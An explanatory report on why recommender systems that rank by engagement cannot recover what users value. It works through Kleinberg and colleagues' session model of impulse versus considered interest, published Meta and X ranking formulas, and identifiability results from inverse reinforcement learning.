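# Why a platform that sees only clicks cannot see what its users value

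## What a platform records and what it is meant to serve

Recommender systems are programs that choose the few items a person sees next from far more material than anyone could look through. They order the posts on Facebook and X, choose the next video on YouTube and fill the home page of Netflix. The companies that run them usually say the aim is to show people what they will value. The programs mostly have to work from a record of what people did: which items they clicked, how long they watched and when they left. Economists and psychologists have long asked how well people's behavior reflects what they value, and recommender systems have made this a practical question for computer scientists.

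Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, introduce the difficulty with an example of a party. A guest stands next to a bowl of potato chips and, almost without noticing, eats nearly all of them. The host sees the nearly empty bowl and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may be hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach, but will eat a second helping anyway if it arrives. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. The host isn't selling chips and only wants the guest to have a good evening, but the bowl looks the same whether the guest wants more chips or wants to stop eating them.

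The host is a *helper*, meaning any person or system that chooses on someone's behalf, such as a feed ranker, a browser extension or a chat assistant. Economists would call the guest the *principal*, whose interests the arrangement is meant to serve, and the host the *agent*, which acts for the principal.

*Utility*, or welfare, means how well an outcome serves the person by some stated standard. The standard has to be stated because researchers use different ones. Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into an impulsive self, which takes the next chip because it is there, and a forward-looking self, which has in mind how many chips to eat. They count only the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's own. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, use a more demanding standard: what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate.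 In the party example, the guest's considered judgement the next morning is close enough to either standard.

*Engagement* is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time or session length. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines it as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, which he thinks is its great attraction for engineers. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users who keep coming back, or civic life, but a program can't use those goals directly to decide which of two posts to show a particular person first. It can use engagement, because every post in the feed produces an immediate result. Engagement therefore becomes the *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of utility. Companies do replace proxies that produce very bad results. Narayanan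 writes that before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time, which is another form of engagement.

### From a wish to a ranking

Suppose someone is in bed at 11:30 p.m., when she meant to be asleep, and an app starts playing a clip. The clip's utility to her, meaning its worth by her own considered standard, is close to zero. She watches it anyway because watching takes no effort and stopping takes a little. The app records that she watched all 40 seconds of a 40-second clip. A statistical model trained on a very large number of such records raises its estimate that she will finish similar clips. The next time she opens the app, it ranks similar clips higher, which shapes her next decision about what to watch.

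The platform's record starts at the logged event, so it has to infer whatever came before, and for that it needs some account of how wishes turn into actions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), by the same three researchers and Jens Ludwig, compares the platform to a submarine commander who has no windows and knows only how long sound waves take to return. The commander can convert those times into distances because physics gives the speed of sound in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. A list of clicks is much easier to mistake for a list of things somebody likes than echo times are for a picture of the sea, because clicking and liking so often go together. According to the article, people who build algorithms routinely treat clicks as likes.

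### What the logs contain

Meta publishes descriptions of its ranking systems that cover the visible half of this chain in some detail. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers the posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, cuts them down to about 500 with a lightweight model, predicts what the user will do with each, and sorts them by score. Many of the inputs are counts over fixed windows:

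- seconds spent on status updates in the past 14 days
- quick scrolls past the same friend's posts in the past 7 days
- videos skipped within a two-hour window
- videos watched for more than 30 seconds in the past 14 days

On the same page, Meta writes that it wants people to see "content you enjoy and find interesting". Two sentences later, it says its models select "content you're most likely to engage with". Meta gives no argument on the page that selecting for engagement gives people content they enjoy and find interesting.

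The companion page for short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, lists ten predictions, including how long someone will watch a reel, whether they will finish it, and whether they will like it. Two concern displeasure and estimate how likely the user is to hide a reel or ask for less of its kind. Another estimates how likely the user is to move on to the next reel after watching one. This is roughly equivalent to the party host counting how often the guest reaches back into the bowl.

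X, formerly Twitter, has released the code itself, in January 2026 according to the trade publication PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation for the May update, from X (2026), shows how the log becomes a ranking. A model takes the user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on, and for each candidate post it estimates the probability of fifteen actions. Eleven are things like replying, reposting, clicking, following the author or simply lingering. The other four are marking the post as not interesting, and blocking, muting or reporting. The score is then a weighted sum,

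score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)),

with positive weights on actions such as liking and negative ones on actions such as blocking. Twitter's code release of 2023 had the same kind of formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called that the first time a major social media platform had published one. Whatever X means by relevance, then, this sum is where the ranking gets it from, apart from later adjustments for things like the variety of authors. Utility appears nowhere in it as a separate term.

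Besides clicks, these logs contain explicit complaints, and some contain answers to questions. On its help page for viewers, YouTube lists surveys among its signals and explains that they help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", so the company clearly knows that the two differ. Yet on a help page for video makers that names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal, YouTube also describes a person's watch history as "content they've enjoyed", which the woman in bed would dispute.

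Survey answers are also scarce compared with records of behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking random samples of viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, and calls the responses "extremely sparse". Meta's engineers used the answers to check their earlier rules for guessing interests. Even on this simple question, the rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules had flagged. This is a company's report on its own product, and the survey measured interest in the middle of a viewing session, not how viewers would judge the evening on reflection.

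The logs mainly lack the reason for an action. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of records of when people open apps on their phones, notes that its data can't distinguish deliberate openings from mistaken ones, or messaging a friend from passive scrolling. A platform's own log can tell messaging from scrolling, but it doesn't record why someone kept scrolling. Several people interviewed for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), a study of social media and mental well-being, described content they couldn't look away from, and they believed the platform had counted their staring as interest whether or not they liked what they saw. Interviews can't establish how a ranking system treated anyone's viewing time, but this account is consistent with the published inputs, which measure viewing time the same way whether the viewer is horrified or delighted.

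Other systems that help people have the same gap with different data. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) models a personal assistant that may have any amount of information about the world but gets information about its user only from the sources connected to it. A calendar can show the assistant that two meetings clash, but it carries little information about whether the user is motivated to attend either.

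### Incentives, noise and identification

Arguments about social media often conflate several different reasons why a helper might serve someone badly. The party example separates them fairly well.

Suppose the host owns a chip company. The host may then refill the bowl knowing that the guest would rather not have more. This is a problem of *incentives*, because the helper wants something other than the guest's good. Most popular explanations of unsatisfying feeds are of this kind, and they point to advertising. In an early treatment of the subject, Vendrov and Nixon considered more broadly why companies had not already built recommenders that fit their users' values. Such systems might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or the solution might be a public good in which firms underinvest. Vendrov and Nixon suspected a mixture of difficulty and underinvestment, so they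 did not attribute the problem to greed alone.

Now suppose that the host is kind but has met the guest only once. The guest may have skipped lunch that day or been nervous, so the number of chips they ate that evening is a poor guide to how many they usually eat. This is a problem of *noise*, and more of the same data reduces it. If the errors on different evenings are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of evenings, so an average over a hundred parties is ten times as precise as an observation from one. Large platforms have plenty of data. YouTube says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. Noise is still a problem for new users and for rare signals such as survey answers.

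One problem remains even if the host is kind and has watched the guest at a hundred parties. Suppose the guest eats 30 chips every time. The guest may want all 30, or may want 10 and eat 20 more on impulse. The host records 30 in either case, and another thousand evenings would only confirm that number. Data *identify* a hidden quantity if an unlimited supply of them would settle its value. A count of chips eaten does not identify the number wanted, because the host sees only the total, not how much of it was impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues make this precise with a model of a browsing session, in which a user can stay longer out of lasting interest or on impulse.

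A second invented example, from Kleinberg et al. in *The Inversion Problem*, shows why failures of identification are easy to miss. A "smart" pantry tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. Its maker earns money only if owners like the pantry in the long run and buy another, so the incentives are about as good as a business can offer. The pantry never lets the milk run out, but the owner also has a weakness for Doritos and had been managing it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos disappear whenever they are in stock, the pantry switches to large bags and then orders more of them. It correctly predicts each time that the owner will eat them, so an engineer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would find nothing to fix. The article concludes that "more data alone are not a solution", because better predictions of behaviour need not lead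 to clearer inferences about what lies behind it.

Data of another kind can help, as can a defensible assumption about how the behaviour came about. The same article gives an example from medicine. Developers use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs that read X-rays, and radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Collecting more diagnoses from equally tired doctors would reproduce the errors caused by fatigue. Recording how many hours each doctor had been working would let a developer start to separate fatigue from expertise. The authors knew of no medical algorithm that took fatigue into account.

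These problems arise at different points between a person's utility and the platform's ranking. Incentives matter at the end, when someone chooses what the score will reward. Noise affects the estimate. Identification fails earlier, between the person's utility and the logged event, so neither better conduct by the company nor more computing power can fix it.

### Why assume a helper that means well

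Real platforms have all of these problems at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a user's bad evening. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm's objective as a mixture of making users happier and transferring value from users to the firm. To separate these problems, they assume a platform that pursues only its users' welfare. Any remaining harm must come from how the platform interprets its users' behavior. If such a platform can still harm its users, changing its owner or business model will not be enough to fix the problem. The limit therefore also applies to outsiders with no stake in the platform, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf.

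Readers who think that profit is most of the problem might object that the paper's assumption of good intentions is too generous to companies that sell advertising by the view. The authors argue that experience in other markets suggests the damage done by profit-seeking depends on the details of customers' psychology, so a regulator needs a model of user behaviour to say which practices to restrict. That seems right, but assuming good intentions in a model is not evidence that a company has them. The profit motive and the lack of data on what users value can also reinforce each other, since a firm that earns money from watch time has less reason to look for data that might show the watching to be worthless.

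From here on, the helper means well unless the report explicitly introduces a selfish one. It would move the bowl if it knew the guest wanted it moved.

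## Two users with the same log and different utility

We can use Kleinberg and colleagues' model of browsing sessions to calculate how much we can learn from a record of behaviour about how well a session served the user.

### How a session runs

A platform shows a user a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the user's forward-looking self. Spending the time an item takes on something else, such as sleep, would have been worth W. While the user is still interested, the average net gain per item is v − W.

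After each item, the forward-looking self still wants to continue with probability q, called the *span*. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to it while each lowers its utility by W.

The impulsive self does not plan. Each item appeals to it with probability p, the item's *moreishness*. If the item appeals, the user moves on to the next one before the forward-looking self considers whether to stay. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides.

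While the user is interested, impulse does not affect their behavior, because both selves would continue. Once the interest has gone, the user stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Each session therefore consists of some items the user wanted, possibly followed by an overrun of items viewed only on impulse.

The average lengths follow from a standard fact about waiting. If an event has the same chance of happening at every step, the average wait is one divided by that chance, so it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so the user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The overrun ends with probability 1 − p at each opportunity. The first opportunity comes straight after the last wanted item, so the overrun may be zero items long, and its average length is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or p/(1 − p). Together these give

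mean session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Wanted items bring v − W each and overrun items bring −W each, so

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app. It allows for its own weakness (economists call such a person "sophisticated") and stays away if the expected utility is negative, in which case session length and utility are both zero.

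If p is zero, the second term in each formula disappears and utility is (v − W) times the session length. For content of a given value, longer sessions then mean happier users. This is *revealed preference*, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Under this assumption, a well-meaning platform could reasonably try to make sessions longer.

### Swapping the two probabilities

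Ruth and Colin are invented users. For both of them, an average item is worth v = 3 and the time it takes is worth W = 1.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Moreishness p | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Span q | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wanted items per session | 4 | 2 |
| Overrun items per session | 1 | 3 |
| Mean session length | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility | 7 | 1 |

Ruth gains 2 on each of four items and loses 1 on the fifth. Colin gains 2 on each of two items, then loses most of that gain on later items. A platform that records only how many items each user watched has an average of five for both.

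An engineer might hope that the averages hide some difference in the pattern, for example that Colin has more very long sessions. He doesn't. A session of t items could consist of one wanted item and t − 1 overrun items, or two wanted and t − 2 overrun, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all these cases gives

P(length = t) = (1 − p)(1 − q)(pᵗ⁻¹ + pᵗ⁻²q + … + qᵗ⁻¹).

Swapping p and q only reverses the order of the terms in the last bracket, so both users have the same share of sessions at every length, including 12.5% at one item, 15.6% at two and 14.8% at three. Kleinberg and colleagues make the general point that a platform can't tell span from moreishness by watching what people do within sessions. The exact symmetry isn't one of their numbered results, but it can be deduced from a step in one of their proofs, where session length is the sum of two independent waiting times, minus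 one.

With a large enough log, the engineer can work out that the two numbers are 0.5 and 0.75. The share of two-item sessions divided by the share of one-item sessions is p + q, here 1.25, and the share of one-item sessions then gives the product pq. But no number of additional sessions would show which of the two is the moreishness.

The average value of an item is even harder to infer, because v does not appear in the formula for length. If Ruth's items were worth 1.25 each, her expected utility would be zero, and if they were worth 10, it would be 35. She would watch five items on average in either case. Even someone who knew which of her numbers was p could conclude only that her utility isn't negative, since she keeps coming back.

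Impulse also accounts for much of the evidence in the log. Three of every five items in Colin's history are ones he didn't want, and a program that learns from his viewing counts them the same as the other two. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly claims that recommender systems in general learn from behaviour that over-represents fast, emotional reactions.

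### What happens when the platform maximises length

Suppose the platform wants Colin to enjoy himself, measures his enjoyment by session length, and can change how moreish his feed is. His span stays at 0.5 and the average value stays at 3.

| Moreishness p | Mean session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

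Until he quits, length and utility always add up to 6. He wants two items on average whatever the platform does, so every item it adds is overrun and lowers his utility by exactly 1.

Proposition 3.1 in the paper generalises this. If moreishness is the only thing that changes, the value of p that maximises session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as the user gets anything at all out of visiting, the platform can raise p slightly and lengthen the sessions without losing the visit. It runs out of room only when the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away, which happens at

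p = 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W),

or 0.8 for Colin.

A team running experiments along this path would see only successes up to p = 0.8, because each increase in p lengthens the sessions, and by a larger amount as p rises. One more small increase cuts the average session from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They give no figures for that, so it is best read as an everyday observation. The model does show that a user can quit suddenly without any change in taste or earlier fall in engagement.

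Platforms can probably affect whether people keep watching. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment on a video site built for research. The researchers varied only how the site chose recommendations on the page where a video plays, and kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same. The results were consistent with this change affecting whether users went on to another video, and so how many they watched in a session.

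### Junk food and salad

Engineers choose features they can observe, such as a video's topic or length, rather than setting p directly. Each choice brings some combination of p, q and v that they can't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of all combinations a platform can reach its *content manifold*. Here the geometric term just means a collection of points in a space whose axes are p, q and v.

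Longer sessions can come with higher or lower utility, depending on which parameters the platform changes. At p = 0, q = 0.5 and v = 3, the average session is 2 items long and utility is 4. If one team finds better material, raising q to 0.75 and v to 3.25, the average session doubles to 4 items and utility rises to 9. If another team instead makes the original material more moreish, raising p to two thirds, it reports the same increase in session length, but utility falls to 2.

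The paper compares the better material to salad and the moreish material to junk food, but a lot of content is presumably a bit of both. A funny video can be hard to stop watching and also worth watching. If value rises with moreishness according to v = 3 + 2p, with q still at 0.5, the user's utility climbs from 4 at p = 0 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, when the average session is roughly 9.5 items long. Maximising length is a bad policy here, but removing everything moreish would also leave the user with a fifth less utility than the best attainable.

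Platforms can also mix sources. Another of the paper's results is that a feed that draws each item at random from several sources behaves like a single source with the weighted average of their p, q and v. If a platform mixes the harmless feed in Colin's table (p = 0) half and half with the most moreish one he will tolerate (p = 0.8), p becomes 0.4. His utility is then about 3.3, much nearer to the harmless feed's 4 than to the moreish feed's 0. Overrun grows slowly when p is low and very steeply as p approaches 1, so diluting the most moreish material helps more than one might expect.

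### When length and utility diverge

Theorem 4.1 in the paper covers every possible content manifold. Suppose the content that maximises session length gives the user strictly less utility than the best available content, and the best content gives strictly shorter sessions. Then at least one of two things must be true of the length-maximising content:

- it is more moreish than the best content
- it has a longer span but a lower average value

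The proof is by elimination. If the length-maximising content is no more moreish, it does not have a longer overrun, so the extra length must come from span. The user then gets more wanted items with no extra overrun, and can be worse off only if each item is worth less.

A user can watch for longer and get less value without acting on impulse. Suppose someone wants to learn how to fix a tap. A good pair of videos might have q = 0.5 and v = 5, for an average length of 2 and a utility of 8. A padded series that spreads out the same instructions might have q = 0.8 and v = 2, for an average length of 5 and a utility of 5. The viewer wants to watch every instalment of the series because they still can't fix the tap, and a platform that maximises length will choose the padded series.

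*Engagement Maximization* (2022) reaches a starker result for users with perfect self-control. In its model, a provider of useful information tries to hold the attention of a fully rational user, who ends up no better off than with no information at all. Weak self-control is therefore not the whole explanation. The mechanism differs from the one in Colin's case, but in both models whoever maximises use needs to leave the user only just enough benefit to keep coming back.

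Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which session length is a good proxy. If no content has moreishness above some limit α, and every item type's average value lies within β of a common figure v₀, then maximising length costs the user at most

2β × (mean length under the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

Both terms approach zero as α and β do. Take v₀ = 3, W = 1, and a best feed that keeps users for five items on average. If α and β are both 0.1, the loss is at most about 1.3 out of a utility of roughly 10, which few companies would worry about. If α is 0.8, the bound on the loss is more than 13, which exceeds the user's entire utility, so the guarantee is useless.

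But both conditions concern quantities the platform can't see. With v = 4 and W = 1, a feed with p = 0.1 and q = 0.75 gives a utility of 11.9, and a feed with p = 0.75 and q = 0.1 gives 0.3, yet the two feeds' session lengths follow the same distribution. A company might well be right that its content is mostly salad, but it would need other evidence, such as survey answers, to show it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

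The model is deliberately simple, and some of its results are more robust than others. It assumes that items are independent and that the platform doesn't adjust the feed during a session, so the fortieth video is as likely to tempt the user as the first. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on two sets of short-video records, one covering 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions. They found that the more people had already watched in a session, the more strongly they responded to the current video, until fatigue set in after an average of 6.7 minutes in one set and 4.9 in the other.

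That counts against independence, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone in the mood for videos will watch a lot both early on and later, even if the early videos have no effect on the later ones. Xu and colleagues call their outcome "utility", but they calculate it from predicted clicks and the share of each video watched, so it measures engagement. Their records can't show whether people who became more absorbed were enjoying themselves more.

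Kleinberg and colleagues also try a version in which interest fades differently. Each item is worth a fixed fraction γ of the one before, and the user plans to stop at a certain point but may continue past it on impulse. With v = 3, W = 1 and γ = 0.8, the average session is five items when p is zero. As p rises, sessions lengthen, then drop by one item when the user moves the planned stop earlier, then lengthen again. This happens four times before the user quits for good at about p = 0.91, when sessions average 11 items. The user still quits suddenly, but the platform now gets some warning.

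The exact swap between p and q fails in the alternative version, where interest fades from one item to the next. No session there ends before the planned stop, so anyone confident that interest fades in this way could estimate the stop from the shortest sessions and p, the moreishness, from the rate at which longer ones tail off. They still could not work out utility from the log. For example, two users might both have p = 0.5. The first values the first item at 3 and each later item at 80% of the one before, while the second values the first item at 30 and each later item at half the one before. According to the paper's formulas, both plan to stop at the same point and their session lengths have the same distribution, with an average of six items, but the first user's utility is about 5 and the second's is about 53.

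A more worrying assumption is that users correctly predict the average utility of a visit, even if they don't know p or q. Without this assumption, utility could fall below zero in the model. Suppose Colin's feed has p = 0.9 but he believes it is 0.75. He expects a utility of 1, so he opens the app, and on average he watches 11 items and gets a utility of −5. As long as he doesn't learn from this, the platform can keep raising p without losing him. Proposition 3.1 is too optimistic for users like him, because maximising length can leave them worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

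There is some evidence on overrun, which is related to forecasting but not the same. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked them about 1,445 social media sessions shortly after each one ended. Regret correlated at 0.20 with session length and at 0.48 with how far people felt they had exceeded their intended time. This roughly fits the model, in which overrun does the harm. However, people reported regret and overrun at the same moment, and someone who regrets a session may be more inclined to say that it ran too long.

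These answers don't show whether people forecast well. In the model, a user who wants two items may know that she will probably watch five, and start anyway because the first two are worth it. She would report an overrun and perhaps some regret, without having misjudged anything. To test the assumption, researchers would have to ask people before a session both how long they expect it to last and how long they want it to last.

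The basic model also shows items one at a time, whereas many sites show a page of options. In an extension, Kleinberg and colleagues let the user scan several previews and take the first that appeals to impulse. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, a page with five tempts the user 67% of the time. A longer list also gives the forward-looking self a better choice when it is in control. The number of options that maximises session length tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. But the paper gives a counterexample in which the longer list is better for the user and leads to less viewing, because the risk of getting hooked makes the user choosier about staying.

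Later models keep the conflict between the two selves and change the details. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the rational self decides whether to engage, and the impulsive self decides for how long. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives users one utility function for what they really want and another for what they choose, and finds that engagement may be an unreliable guide to what they really want. The problem therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of equations. But each model assumes from the start that choices and real wants can differ, so the models aren't independent evidence that they do in real people.

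Finally, the model reduces the log to session length, which its authors say they did for simplicity. Real logs hold much more, and some companies judge their changes by other measures. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment at Netflix, estimates that about two months of improvements to the recommendation algorithm increased the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. In the model, the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, so a count of visits carries information that session length lacks. To distinguish Ruth from Colin, any other signal would likewise have to respond differently to an item the user wants and an item the user merely can't resist, which a "like" tapped on impulse would not do.

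## Why choices alone do not reveal welfare

Session length is ambiguous, but a platform can also observe what people choose when it offers them several things. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on what they buy, with no claims about what goes on in their minds. Kleinberg et al. cite his paper as an early argument for focusing on behaviour. Under this theory, a shopper who buys apples when she could have afforded pears reveals that she prefers apples. Samuelson's main requirement is that her choices be consistent, so she must not buy the pears on another day when she could also afford the apples.

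If a shopper's choices never contradict each other, even indirectly (as they would if she chose apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples), a single ranking can account for all of them. An economist can use that ranking to predict a good deal about what she will buy at other prices. The ranking describes her choices, but it may not measure how well off they leave her. Someone who clicks on the most lurid headline every time she opens a news app is choosing consistently, but that doesn't show that she is better off for reading the stories.

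Even people with excellent self-control can make choices that don't serve their own welfare. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where someone else's suffering makes a person feel worse, from commitment, where a person acts because they think something is wrong, whether or not it affects how they feel. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off. For example, if a reader deliberately works through a long report on a famine because she thinks she ought to, her choice is not evidence that she enjoyed reading it.

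According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that getting what one prefers usually contributes to being well off but is not the same thing. In his view, most people choose with their own good in mind and have reasonable beliefs about it, so their preferences are decent evidence of their welfare. Preferences are poor evidence when those beliefs are false, when people consciously act against their own interests, or when a problematic psychological mechanism produced the preference. These problems probably affect clicks on headlines more often than furniture purchases.

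People's choices are often inconsistent. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12, though both groups would go home with either a mug or some money. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to choose something like a Mars bar over an apple if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Neither experiment shows which of the inconsistent choices was the mistake.

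### What stays hidden when people choose well

Computer scientists face a version of this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program observes someone's actions and looks for a *reward function* that would make them sensible. The reward function lists how much each action in each situation is worth to that person. Most of this work assumes that people are rational, or rational apart from random mistakes.

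*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists reasons why we can't infer a unique reward function from someone's choices, even if they are perfectly rational. A constant reward fits every log, because someone who values everything equally could behave in any way. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes no choice. Two quite different sets of rewards may also happen to lead to the same actions.

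Oddly, it helps if people make mistakes. Suppose a reader picks between two stories, and the first is worth more to her by an amount d. If she always picks the better one, the log looks the same whether d is 1 or 100. A common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, has her pick the first story with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. With β = 1, she picks it 73% of the time if d is 1 and 95% of the time if d is 3. The frequency now reveals the size of the preference, but only to someone who already knows β, because d = 1 with β = 3 also gives 95%.

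In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains ambiguous with unlimited data from such a chooser, even when β is known. One ambiguity is how reward is divided between moments. Suppose a reader clicks on a headline and then reads the article, and she discounts the second step by a factor of 0.9. If the click is worth 0 and the article 1, the total is worth 0.9 to her when she sees the headline. If the click is a thrill worth 1.8 and the article a disappointment worth −1, the total is 1.8 − 0.9, which is also 0.9, so she clicks equally often in both cases.

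Clicks also don't reveal how much a user values each possible outcome of a gamble. Suppose half the links of some kind lead to good articles and half to bad ones, and she can't tell them apart beforehand. Her clicks then depend only on the average value, and an average of 1 could come from articles worth 1 each or from articles worth 4 and −2. In the framework of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reward functions like these belong to the same group, and a learning program could settle on any of them even with infinite data.

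Skalse and colleagues stress that this is harmless for many purposes. A program that only has to choose well for her in the same surroundings can usually work with any reward function in the group. But the differences between those functions can matter when the surroundings change. Suppose the app begins to print the gist of each article under its headline, so that she gets the article without clicking. This helps her if the article was worth 1 to her and annoys her if it was worth −1. For the ambiguity about gambles, Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned value of an action could be any number wherever actions have different consequences from those in the original setting. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, which seems right for links.

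Observing rational people in different environments can reveal preferences that their choices in a single environment do not. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows, for a standard model of noisy choice, that observing behaviour under the same rewards in sufficiently different environments determines those rewards up to an added constant. A platform that constantly experiments on its own design sees its users in many environments, so it might learn a great deal about them this way. But this method works only if users reliably act on what they want, apart from noise of a known form.

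### When nobody knows how wanting leads to doing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They explain behaviour using a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the rewards into actions. The planner includes all of a person's good sense, habits and weaknesses. They also consider the best case for the observer, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation and has nothing left to learn from watching.

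Take a reader whose app shows her one lurid headline and one plain one, and who always clicks on the lurid one. Three different pairs fit her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for the lurid story | Reward for the plain story |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: picks the lurid story whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

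In the first row the reader gets the story she wants, in the second she gets the worse one every time, and in the third she doesn't care. All three rows predict every future click correctly, so more clicks can't show which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this: for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the rewards and simply produce the behaviour. So without an assumption about the planner, a click log can't rule out any reward function.

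A helper in this position can do no better than guess. Suppose it must pick one of the two stories for her, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always picks the same one, it may give her a story worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and nothing in the log can reduce it further. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that any policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

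The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits, can't rule out the anti-rational reader, even though most people will find her absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. All three rows of the table come close to that minimum, because each needs only that description plus a line or two, such as "give 1 point for whatever she does, then pick the action with the most points".

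The rational and anti-rational rows differ by little more than a pair of minus signs. We can change a realistic account of a person in the same way, by reversing the sign of everything she wants and having the planner pursue the opposite of those reversed wants. This makes the program hardly any longer.

A believable account probably needs a longer program than any of the three rows. Perhaps the reader slightly prefers plain stories, but lurid words catch her eye, especially when she is tired. The program would have to specify which words catch her eye, how strongly, and at what hour. The paper's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. A full account would also have to include the fact that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a believable account needs a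 longer program is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved, though the sign reversal doesn't depend on it. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a perverse one could give the right answer the shortest code.

People do judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible, which they can't have got from observation alone. The theorem therefore leaves room for inference, but only if a platform adds assumptions that the log can't confirm. The session model of Kleinberg and colleagues makes one such assumption, about how the two selves share control, and even then utility remains undetermined.

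A platform is unlikely to have users who are anti-rational about everything, but it will have many who choose sensibly among football reports and badly among stories about scandals. The assumption that users mostly pick what they want would be correct for such a person overall, but wrong for their choices among scandal stories.

### What to add to the log

Some economists discard the choices they distrust. Infante and colleagues summarise a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who describe each choice by its options and its *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation that may affect behaviour but shouldn't count, such as the position of the cakes on a cafeteria counter. If someone prefers A to B however these conditions change, the criterion ranks A above B for that person. If the preference changes with the conditions, the criterion doesn't rank the two. To rank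 more options, an analyst can delete "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intended.

Suppose a reader picks the lurid story at midnight and the plain one at lunchtime. Counting both choices gives no ranking, but discarding the midnight choice ranks the plain story higher. This method requires much less than a full theory of her mind, and it gives no ranking when the remaining choices conflict. But someone has to decide that midnight choices are suspect and lunchtime ones aren't, because the log records the time of each click but not whether her judgment was impaired. If she picks the lurid story at all hours, discarding some of those choices won't change the result.

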